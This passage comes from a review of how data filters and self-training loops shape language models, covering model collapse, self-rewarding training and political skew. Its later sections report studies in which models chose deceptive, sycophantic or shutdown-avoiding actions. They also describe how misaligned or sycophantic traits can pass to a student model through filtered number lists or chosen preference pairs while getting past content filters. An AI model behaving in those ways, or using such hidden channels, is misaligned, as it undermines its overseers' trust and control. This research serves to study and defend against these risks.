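Other methods use the model's own signals to improve calibration. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, train models while they are in use, without labelled answers, and report reducing ECE by 56 to 78% across four small models. The method trains only when the type of question changes, on 6 to 26% of the questions it receives. Self-generated signals can evidently reduce overconfidence when the goal of training is calibration rather than accuracy.

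The strongest apparent counterexample uses an answer key. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, using the model's own solutions for mathematics and trivia. For each mathematics problem, they sampled several solutions and kept the first with the correct final answer. For trivia, they sampled until the model's answer matched the reference. They compared supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce the selected text, with two methods based on rewards or preferences.

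| Training | Average accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning with verified rewards | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Direct training on preference pairs | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training greatly improved both calibration and discrimination, most clearly in trivia. In one group of mid-ranked trivia questions, the original model was 100% confident but right only 45% of the time. After supervised training, the corresponding group averaged 46% confidence and 44% accuracy. The researchers say the other two methods made confidence less reliable, but the averages support this only in part. Both methods reduced ECE, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy, and only training on preference pairs lowered AUROC.

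However, the supervised model learned from more than its own correct answers. For four of the seven tasks, the training data used the original datasets' labels. For mathematics and trivia, the training data also included examples in which the model had to say whether one of its own answers was correct. Some of these answers were right and some wrong, and each was labelled accordingly. The researchers measured confidence in those two tasks by asking the same question, "Is this answer correct?", and reading the probability of "Yes", so the model had already practised the judgement they were testing.

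If a filter had discarded the mistakes, "Yes" would always have been the right response, and the model could have minimised its training loss by giving "Yes" a probability close to 100%. Because the training data included labelled mistakes, the model did best by matching its confidence to how often that kind of answer was right. Xie and colleagues show that a model can learn good calibration from its own answers, but their method requires keeping the wrong answers and knowing which ones they are.

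## What happens when a model selects its own data over many rounds?

A filter's slight preference can grow into a strong one if each model trains on text that the previous model wrote and the filter kept. Under simple assumptions, a short formula gives how fast this happens.

### The repeated-selection formula

Write *p*₀(*x*) for the share of text *x* in the first model's output and *k*(*x*) for the probability that the filter keeps it. After filtering, the share of *x* is proportional to *p*₀(*x*) × *k*(*x*). If the next model reproduces this mix exactly, its output becomes the new pool, and the filter multiplies each share by *k*(*x*) again. After *n* rounds:

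share of *x* = *p*₀(*x*) × *k*(*x*)^*n* ÷ total of *p*₀ × *k*^*n* over all texts

In the hedging example from the first section, the filter keeps 20% of hedged answers and 40% of the others, so each round halves the ratio of hedged to unhedged answers. The share of hedged answers falls from 30% to 17.6%, then 9.7%, then 5.1%. After ten rounds, about one answer in 2,400 contains a hedge.

A much weaker preference produces the same result more slowly. If the filter kept hedged answers 38% of the time instead of 20%, it would take about 14 rounds to do what the stronger filter does in one. An audit of a single round could easily miss a preference that weak.

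A filter's effect doesn't compound if it keeps every text that passes a fixed test and drops every text that fails. In that case, *k* is always 1 or 0, so raising it to a power changes nothing, and all the selection happens in the first round. A filter that keeps the top 10% of each new pool removes more text every round, because its cut-off rises as the pool changes.

The formula assumes that the keep probabilities stay the same from round to round, that the next model copies the kept mix without error, and that it trains on nothing else. Real training violates all three assumptions to some degree.

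### Fresh data and changing judges

Adding human text to each round's training data slows the decline and can stop it. The table continues the hedging example, assuming that 30% of the human texts contain a hedge and that the developer does not filter them. In the last column, the developer instead keeps the original data and adds an equal-sized batch of filtered model text each round.

| Round | Filtered model text only | 10% fresh human text | 50% fresh human text | All earlier data kept |
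|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 18.9% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 12.4% | 21.8% | 20.4% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 8.9% | 21.1% | 18.1% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 5.6% | 20.8% | 12% |
| Eventually | 0% | 5.6% | 20.8% | 0% |

Including a constant share of human text in each round keeps hedges from disappearing, but their share can still settle at a low level. That level is even lower if the human text goes through the same filter. When half the data is human, hedges would then settle at 12% instead of 20.8%. Keeping all the earlier data only delays the loss, because the original texts make up less and less of the total.

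If the judge changes between rounds, the formula multiplies the different keep probabilities instead of raising one to a power. A judge that favoured hedges two to one could undo a round of selection by a judge that disfavoured them two to one. In practice, the later judge could restore only the hedges that the model still sometimes writes.

In self-rewarding training, the judge trains on the same selected text as the writer, so its preferences may shift along with the writing. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a similar situation, in which users' tastes change as they see more of the model's output. It lists preference drift as a risk alongside loss of diversity, and treats the choice of real data as a way to steer the outcome.

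For tasks without a clear test of correctness, *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that stability comes from a reference that stays fixed while the model changes. A fixed reference can't drift, but any bias in it skews selection in the same direction every round.

Errors in a consistent direction add up over many rounds, whereas random errors partly cancel out. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) simulates two ways of repeatedly estimating an average from the previous round's samples. The unbiased method uses 100 samples per round. The biased method uses 200 but adds a small constant error, chosen so that both methods have the same expected squared error after one round. After ten rounds, the biased method's expected squared error works out to 5.5 times that of the unbiased one.

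### Model collapse

A model can also lose variety without any filter. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* how models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output gradually lose rare content, a process known as model collapse. A finite sample misses some rare texts by chance, so the next model can't learn from them.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates this result for a bell curve. Each round draws samples from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. If the new samples replace the old ones every time, the curve's spread eventually shrinks to zero.

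Keeping the old data prevents collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) recounts experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which neither language models nor image generators collapsed when each new model was trained on the original real data plus all the synthetic data so far. When old samples are kept in the bell curve example, with 100 new ones a round, the expected variance settles at about 98% of its original value. Without a filter, each new batch is much like the data already collected, so adding it does little harm.

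Many demonstrations of collapse use small models, but larger ones also get worse. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, continued pretraining two OLMo-2 models for three rounds, training each model in each round on a billion tokens it had just written. When the models wrote without a prompt, the average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9% to 58.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 65.3% to 63.6% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

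The damage was modest. The researchers attribute it to the synthetic text's poor quality, and they found no consistent link between benchmark scores and how varied the text was. GPT-4o preferred the original training text to the smaller model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three. The researchers conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on the knowledge people build into the process, for example through well-chosen prompts and filters.

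### Can selection prevent collapse?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show that even an unreliable filter can make synthetic data useful. In their theory, a model learns to sort examples into two classes from synthetic labels, some of which are wrong. Suppose the filter keeps right labels with probability *R* and wrong ones with probability *W*. Right labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering as long as the original share of wrong labels is below a breakdown point:

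breakdown point = *R* ÷ (*R* + *W*)

A filter that keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 75%. With unlimited data, the trained model is perfectly accurate if fewer than 75% of the labels are wrong before filtering, and always wrong if more than 75% are. The theory covers a single round and only the correctness of labels, so it doesn't cover traits such as hedging.

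Feng and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the filtering itself. They trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The model often produced the right answer without ranking it first. When it generated 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the one it assigned the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time, slightly worse than producing a single answer in the usual way (20.2%).

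Self-selection worked better for news summaries. The researchers trained Llama 2 on an eighth of a dataset, had it summarise every article and kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity. A model trained on these outperformed the original. The filter chose among articles as well as summaries, and most of the articles were new to the model, so the selected data still contained outside information. The researchers suggest that self-selection favoured examples easy to learn.

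Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to select Llama 2's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random.

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a model can avoid collapse by using its own confidence to filter its outputs, even if it never sees new real data. Collapse here means that errors grow from round to round. Preventing that growth is a more modest goal than improving the model, so the proof is compatible with the failure on eigenvalues.

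Nakamura and colleagues tried a similar filter for one round, using the smaller OLMo-2 model. They generated three times as much text as they needed and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity.

| Training text | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.9% |
| Unfiltered | 59.5% |
| Lowest perplexity | 59.8% |
| Middle perplexity | 59.9% |
| Highest perplexity | 59.5% |

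Filtering didn't produce a gain, though it may have prevented a small loss. Sumit and colleagues point out that studies of such remedies measure accuracy, perplexity and similar quantities, but not changes in the model's confidence. A confidence filter could therefore stop collapse and still leave the model overconfident.

### Early gains and later limits

An outside verifier adds information that the model lacks, but it also adds its own errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that repeatedly estimates the coefficients of a linear equation. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts synthetic examples that are close enough to that estimate's predictions.

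Early on, the filter makes the estimates less noisy by removing examples that are far off. As the rounds continue, with more accepted examples in each, the estimate moves towards the verifier's belief. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster but doesn't change the value it approaches.

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier believes it is 10.5, and each round moves the model halfway to the verifier's belief. A model that starts at 12 improves in every round, and its error eventually falls from 2 to 0.5. But a model that starts at 9.8 improves only once:

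| Round | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 10.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10.41 | 0.41 |
| Eventually | 10.50 | 0.50 |

A developer who checked only the first round would conclude that the filter works. But how long the gains last depends on how good the model already is compared with the verifier, so a verifier that helps a weak model can hold back a strong one.

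Yi and colleagues saw early gains followed by a plateau in practice too. They trained an image generator on 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. Image quality came close to that of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits (21.2 against 17.6, where lower is better). However, the verifier had also been trained on those 60,000 digits. Verifiers trained on fewer images brought smaller gains, and with some, quality stopped improving early or got worse.

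The researchers selected the top 10% separately for each digit. They explain that digits that were easy to generate would otherwise have dominated the training data, even though the verifier's criterion was realism.

The amount of data in each round also affects the outcome. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), when every round used the same amount of data, models trained on answers selected by a reward model improved at first and then got worse. Models improved more steadily when the amount increased each round, although some still declined after very long training.

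### When selection speeds collapse

Qiao and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they consider a filter that keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target. A hospital, for example, might keep only synthetic records that resemble those of its own patients. Qiao and colleagues prove that, in their model, the spread of the data shrinks to zero even if the developer keeps all the earlier data, including the original real data. The decline is fast at first and then slow, as in the last column of the hedging table.

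They also simulated 200 rounds with four other kinds of data, including data with several clusters and data with many extreme values.

| Procedure | Spread remaining after 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Keep all earlier data, no filter | 95–104% |
| Keep all earlier data, filter towards the target | 1–14% |
| Replace the data each round, filter towards the target | 0% |

Generating more samples per round did not prevent the loss. More data reduces chance variation, but the filter removes variety on purpose.

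The effect varied more on real data. When the reference images were unrepresentative, two of three standard selection methods led to worse pictures of everyday objects than random selection did, while the third led to slightly better ones. All three beat random selection on faces, perhaps because faces are similar enough that even a biased reference set captures most of what they share.

Qiao and colleagues also ran a small test on text. They trained Llama 2 repeatedly on its own news summaries, selecting those that best matched a reference set of technology news. On other topics, the resulting models did worse than models trained on randomly chosen summaries, and this gap appeared early and persisted.

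These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they test different filters and define success differently.

| Study | What the filter favours | Rounds | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Right answers, imperfectly identified | One | Accuracy |
| Fu and colleagues | Answers the model is confident in | Many | Errors that stay bounded |
| Yi and colleagues | Examples that fit the verifier's beliefs | Many | Closeness to the truth |
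| Qiao and colleagues | Examples near a narrow target | Many | Variety |

The repeated-selection formula accounts for much of the difference. Over many rounds, only the texts with the highest keep probability survive, in their original proportions. A filter that accepts all correct answers equally often can therefore leave answers that are both accurate and varied. But if it accepts correct answers with a certain tone slightly more often, only answers with that tone will survive, so the loop could pass a test of accuracy but fail one of variety.

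### Loops that optimise the curator's taste

People select model outputs too, for example when an image generator offers four pictures and the user saves one. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when later models train on the saved pictures. They assume that a curator picks one of *K* candidates according to an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a candidate's chance of being picked is proportional to *e*^*r*, where *r* is its reward.

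When *K* is very large, each round multiplies an output's share by *e*^*r* and rescales the shares to sum to 1. This is the repeated-selection formula with *e*^*r* in place of the keep probability. After *t* rounds, the factor is *e*^(*tr*).

Curating for *t* rounds gives the same solution as reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the penalty for moving away from the original model has a weight of 1/*t*. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a tenth of the penalty that matches one round, even if nobody builds a reward model or intends to optimise anything.

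The process is slower with fewer candidates, because choosing among *K* candidates can make an output at most *K* times as common in one round. But it still ends with the model producing only the outputs that the curator rates highest.

Mixing in real data limits how much the model changes. Ferbach and colleagues prove a fixed bound on how far the model can move from the real data if curated outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training mix, where *K* is the number of candidates each output is chosen from. With four candidates, that means less than a quarter. The guarantee doesn't cover larger shares, though they aren't necessarily unsafe.

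Their most relevant experiment used a filter with no obvious preference for any category of image. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures and the filter kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever the label. The ten categories still became steadily more unbalanced, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When the researchers mixed in real pictures, the categories stayed roughly balanced, and average confidence still rose before levelling off.

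The experiment used images, but the mechanism could also apply to text. A filter that keeps confident answers could favour topics on which the model tends to be confident, even if the score doesn't include topic.

Curators with opposing preferences can preserve a trait that most of them disfavour, provided the majority isn't too large. Suppose half the training text comes from curators who prefer unhedged answers two to one, and half from curators who prefer hedged answers two to one. By the same arithmetic as before, the share of hedged answers moves towards 50% and stays there. Hedged answers disappear only if at least two thirds of the text comes from curators who prefer unhedged ones.

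Qiao and colleagues tested a related remedy, in which ten parties with different reference images scored the same synthetic pictures. The selection method gave diminishing credit for satisfying the same party again, which favored selections that served all ten. On pictures of everyday objects, the image-quality score was 71, compared with 106 for random selection (lower is better). The researchers warn that if most of the parties share a bias, the combined filter could enforce it.

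Some curators may also be hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies a loop in which some people deliberately select misleading examples. Real data pulled the model back towards the original distribution, but a limited amount did not protect the model.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

An early practical test with language models came from Meta and New York University. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers. This was the first model in the series. Each later model came from the same loop:

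1. The current model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. It scores each answer three times from 0 to 5, and the developers average the scores.
3. The developers pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and skip the prompt if the scores are equal.
4. They train the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

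| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.9% | 1,092 characters | 78.7% |
| Second | 15.4% | 1,552 characters | 80.4% |
| Third | 20.4% | 2,552 characters | 81.7% |

The last column shows how often the model, acting as judge, ranked a pair of answers the same way people had. This agreement rose even though the loop added no new examples of judging. A fourth model raised the win rate to 23.0%, a smaller gain than before, and the researchers expected progress to level off.

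The third model's answers were more than twice as long as the first model's. The rubric gave points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise but had no criterion for length. Some of the growth may reflect better coverage. Some may reflect model judges' usual preference for longer answers, since one model judge chose the training data and another measured the result. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain.

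The researchers themselves also compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer, and found the same order of improvement. That makes it less likely that the gains reflect only GPT-4's preferences, although people often prefer longer answers too. Comparing only answers of similar length would be more informative.

The repeated-selection formula describes this loop only loosely, because the judge changed every round and training on pairs pushes a model away from rejected answers as well as towards preferred ones. The second difference matters in practice, because Yuan and colleagues found that adding only the best answers to the training data did not help.

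Some abilities declined while the win rate rose. From the first model to the third, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on the harder part of ARC. MMLU scores didn't change. The researchers suggest that the training prompts had little to do with the skills these benchmarks test. The loop also had no reference answers, so a false statement lowered the score only if the model itself detected and penalized the error.

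## How much of a filter's preference reaches the finished model?

The repeated-selection formula assumes that each new model copies the mix of text its filter kept. Many studies of biased filters don't test this assumption because they examine only the scores or the selected text. Researchers can test it by comparing existing models with their training data, or by changing the data and training a model on each version.

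### Political content in open training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made the first kind of comparison. They took up to 474,000 documents from each of six open datasets and used two language models to label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

They then measured stances on eight policy positions, such as expanding social welfare and restricting migration. A dataset's stance on each position is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total of the two. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the stance is +0.5. To measure the models' stances, the researchers asked each model about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, 2,160 times per statement in varied wordings. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each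 dataset's eight stances and those of the model trained on it.

| Dataset | Model and training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
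| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, supervised post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. The true ratios may be higher, because the labelling models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in validation tests. The correlation between data and model averages 0.88. Olmo 3's stances already point in the same directions before post-training, which suggests that the model acquires them from pretraining text.

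However, the correlation doesn't show that each model learned its stances from its own dataset. The four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at an average of 0.96, so a model that matches one will match the others. If two datasets correlate at 0.96 and a model correlates with the first at 0.88, it must correlate with the second at 0.71 or more, even if it never trained on the second. Each correlation is also calculated from only eight policy positions, and the 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 is 0.46 to 0.98. Ceron and colleagues say their results don't establish that changing the data would change the model's stances.

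### Did filters cause the political skew?

The study is evidence that a skew in the data reaches the model, but also that filters did not cause this particular skew. All four pretraining datasets lean the same way on all eight positions, whereas a skew caused by filters should vary between datasets with different filters. Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3 but has a slightly lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of the four, have the highest ratios.

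This stability is surprising because the WebOrganizer experiments showed that quality classifiers can change the mix of topics a great deal. One possible reason for the stability is that only about 5% of the documents in these datasets take a political side, so what a filter rewards may have little to do with politics.

Filters may still affect how strong a stance is. A correlation of 0.96 means two datasets have a similar pattern across the eight positions, but they could correlate perfectly even if every stance in one were half as strong as in the other. The Pile and RefinedWeb differ significantly from the two Olmo datasets in the strength of their stances on foreign policy and economic policy.

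The comparison also has no unfiltered baseline. All four datasets reflect someone's choice of what to include, so a preference shared by the curators would not show up as a difference between the datasets. A better test would measure the political balance of the same set of web pages before and after each filter.

An effect of curation is more plausible in the post-training datasets. They contain less political text, but that text is much more one-sided. The supervised dataset has significantly stronger stances than the pretraining data on five of the eight positions. Ceron and colleagues examined only the finished datasets, so they can't say whether the difference comes from the choice of prompts, the writing of the answers or the filtering.

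### What large models do with unfiltered text

A filter's preferences would matter less if developers no longer needed the filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tests this possibility by training models on a random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, and on five filtered versions of that sample. Three versions use only one loose rule from a standard pipeline, and the last uses the full DCLM pipeline.

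| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules | Pages that pass all three tests and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Pages that also pass deduplication and DCLM's quality classifier | 2.1% |

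The researchers varied both model size and length of training, repeating the data as often as needed. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on the unfiltered sample did worse than models trained on the output of any of the first four filters, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions.

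The measure of success was how well a model predicted text from three other collections, including FineWeb-Edu, which a quality classifier had selected. So with enough training, a large enough model predicted classifier-selected text better if it trained on everything than if it trained only on filtered pages.

Part of the explanation is that the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a model exhausts quickly. But when the researchers used 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text instead, the unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

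Unfiltered text takes a great deal of computing power to gain its advantage. In models with 1 billion parameters, it overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, but needed about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. Extrapolating to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that unfiltered training would overtake filtered training at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so filters are likely to remain useful for some time.

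### Artificial junk and false statements

To see how much bad text a model can tolerate, the same researchers added two kinds of artificial junk to the unfiltered sample. One was meaningless strings of letters. The other was additional web pages with their words shuffled, up to eight times the size of the original sample.

Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, all but the largest mixture with shuffled pages eventually produced a better model than the original sample alone. Shuffled pages still contain information, since "France" and "Paris" appear together in any word order. Random strings carry no such information, but they also did less harm to larger models.

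The researchers suggest that a large model can learn to recognise junk and handle it separately from ordinary text. Consistent with this explanation, the benefit of adding shuffled pages disappeared when they measured only how well the model predicted the first word or word fragment of a document. At that point the model has no text from which to recognise a shuffled page, so its prediction can depend only on how common each kind of page was in training.

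The same reasoning could apply to tone. A large model trained on both cautious and overconfident writing may be able to continue either, given a clear enough example. But when the context doesn't indicate which tone is wanted, the proportions in the training data could affect which one the model produces. The experiments did not test tone, and they stopped before post-training, which strongly influences a chatbot's default tone.

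False statements are harder to handle separately because they can look exactly like true ones. The researchers expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough pages said it was Copenhagen. They looked for web pages relevant to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Astronomy questions had an average of 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting ones. The imbalance was similar or larger in the other three subjects, so most of the relevant evidence on the unfiltered web was correct, at least in these subjects.

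In the paper's simplified model, a filter improves factual accuracy only if it keeps false statements less often than true ones. GPT-3's quality filter may not do this for news, since it scored reliable and unreliable outlets almost identically. In the model, even a filter that does this can improve accuracy only a little when most of the relevant text is already true.

Dropping filters would remove their implicit values but would not make the training data neutral, because the model would learn from the web's own mix of topics, writers and opinions. Developers would also still use judges and reward models in post-training, and the experiments give no evidence that selection is unnecessary there.

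### Filtering text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering pretraining text changes a model's behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For one model, a word-based filter removed pages that discussed AI or negatively portrayed intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and the researchers replaced these pages with repeats of the remaining ones.

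Two other models were trained on the unfiltered data plus model-written documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios involving risks such as deception, sycophancy and avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training. The added documents depicted scenarios like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote no documents for the second set.

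| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced harmful choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of general ability, and the unfiltered model averaged 49%. A developer who checked only general benchmarks would have seen almost no difference between the models, even though they behaved quite differently in these scenarios.

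Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. A model trained with the good examples did about as well whether or not the rest of its data was filtered. Tice and colleagues suggest that adding examples helped more partly because the filtered data contained almost nothing about how an AI system should act when the stakes are high, whereas many of the added documents described an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

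All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the harmful action less often than the unfiltered model, 9% of the time compared with 34%.

The effect of the bad examples did not last in the same way. Before post-training, the model trained on examples of badly behaved AI made at least as many harmful choices as the unfiltered model, but afterwards it made fewer. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. A skew in pretraining data can therefore affect the finished model in the opposite direction from the base model, so testing only the base model may be misleading.

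The researchers gave another model good examples only in the last 1% of its base training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model that saw such examples throughout. After post-training, this model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model. A filter applied only to a small, late portion of the data may therefore influence behaviour almost as much as one applied to all of it.

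The researchers tested the models only on two-option questions, not on carrying out tasks, and trained each version only once. The filter also removed neutral and positive text about AI, so the result doesn't show that negative portrayals alone caused the harmful choices. The filter's criterion was also explicit. An implicit preference, such as one for a confident tone, would be spread thinly across every subject and could have a much smaller effect.

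### Traits that pass a content filter

Tice and colleagues removed text that openly discussed the subject they cared about, but a trait can also reach a model through text that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), as summarised by Gisler, He and Qiu in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that mentioned the trait and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training.

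Besides harmless preferences, teachers that behaved badly in many situations passed on their bad behavior through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested a stricter content filter on ordinary sentences. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. Training on the remaining text still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with training on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction. The effects for three other animals were small, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

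The student's preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points even when the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased statements openly hostile to them, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The researchers could not entirely rule out subtle differences in meaning, but a second model found few paraphrases that softened the criticism.

### Do teacher and student need the same starting model?

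Cloud and colleagues' explanation assumes that the teacher and student start from the same model. If they do, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject also tends to move the student's parameters towards the teacher's. In their experiments with numbers, traits did not pass between different models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. They trained many small students on number lists and compared them with control students, whose lists came from a teacher with no special preference. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control student, and the typical increase among those students.

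| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 points |
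| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Sharing a model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its written output. In that setting, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random to match only those frequencies. The replacement lists produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models and 5 to 36% in the OLMo models. Nobody reading one list would notice that some numbers were slightly too common, but a model trained on thousands of lists can learn the pattern.

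Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, but only 13% without a prompt.

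Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference without LoRA. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student named cats 3% of the time when all its parameters were trained and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA setting. With 500,000 different lists, full training also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times was much less effective than adding new ones. Large synthetic datasets may therefore carry hidden traits that a small trial run would miss.

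### Passing on a trait by selection alone

In these experiments the teacher wrote the training text, whereas a filter only chooses among existing texts. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether choosing is enough. An unbiased student wrote five number lists for each prompt. A judge from the same model family then scored each list by how much more probable it became when the judge's instructions said that it loved a certain animal:

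score = log P(list | instruction to love the animal) − log P(list | neutral instruction)

The researchers paired the highest-scoring list with the lowest-scoring one and trained the student to prefer the first. This raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control. Reversing the labels on the same pairs lowered it by 7.9 points, which is good evidence that the judge's choices caused the change. The effect was weaker for pandas, and much weaker for cats when the student trained on the chosen lists alone. A second round of judging and training sometimes strengthened the effect.

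Selection can work on existing text too. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) applied a similar score to a real collection of preference pairs and chose subsets that made models sycophantic or misaligned. The subsets affected models other than the one used to choose them.

The selection identity still applies here, but no reader could label the trait that correlates with survival. These researchers selected the data specifically to pass on a trait, so their results show what a filter could do rather than what an ordinary quality filter does. A judge that mainly rewards correct answers would probably pass on much less of any unrelated preference.

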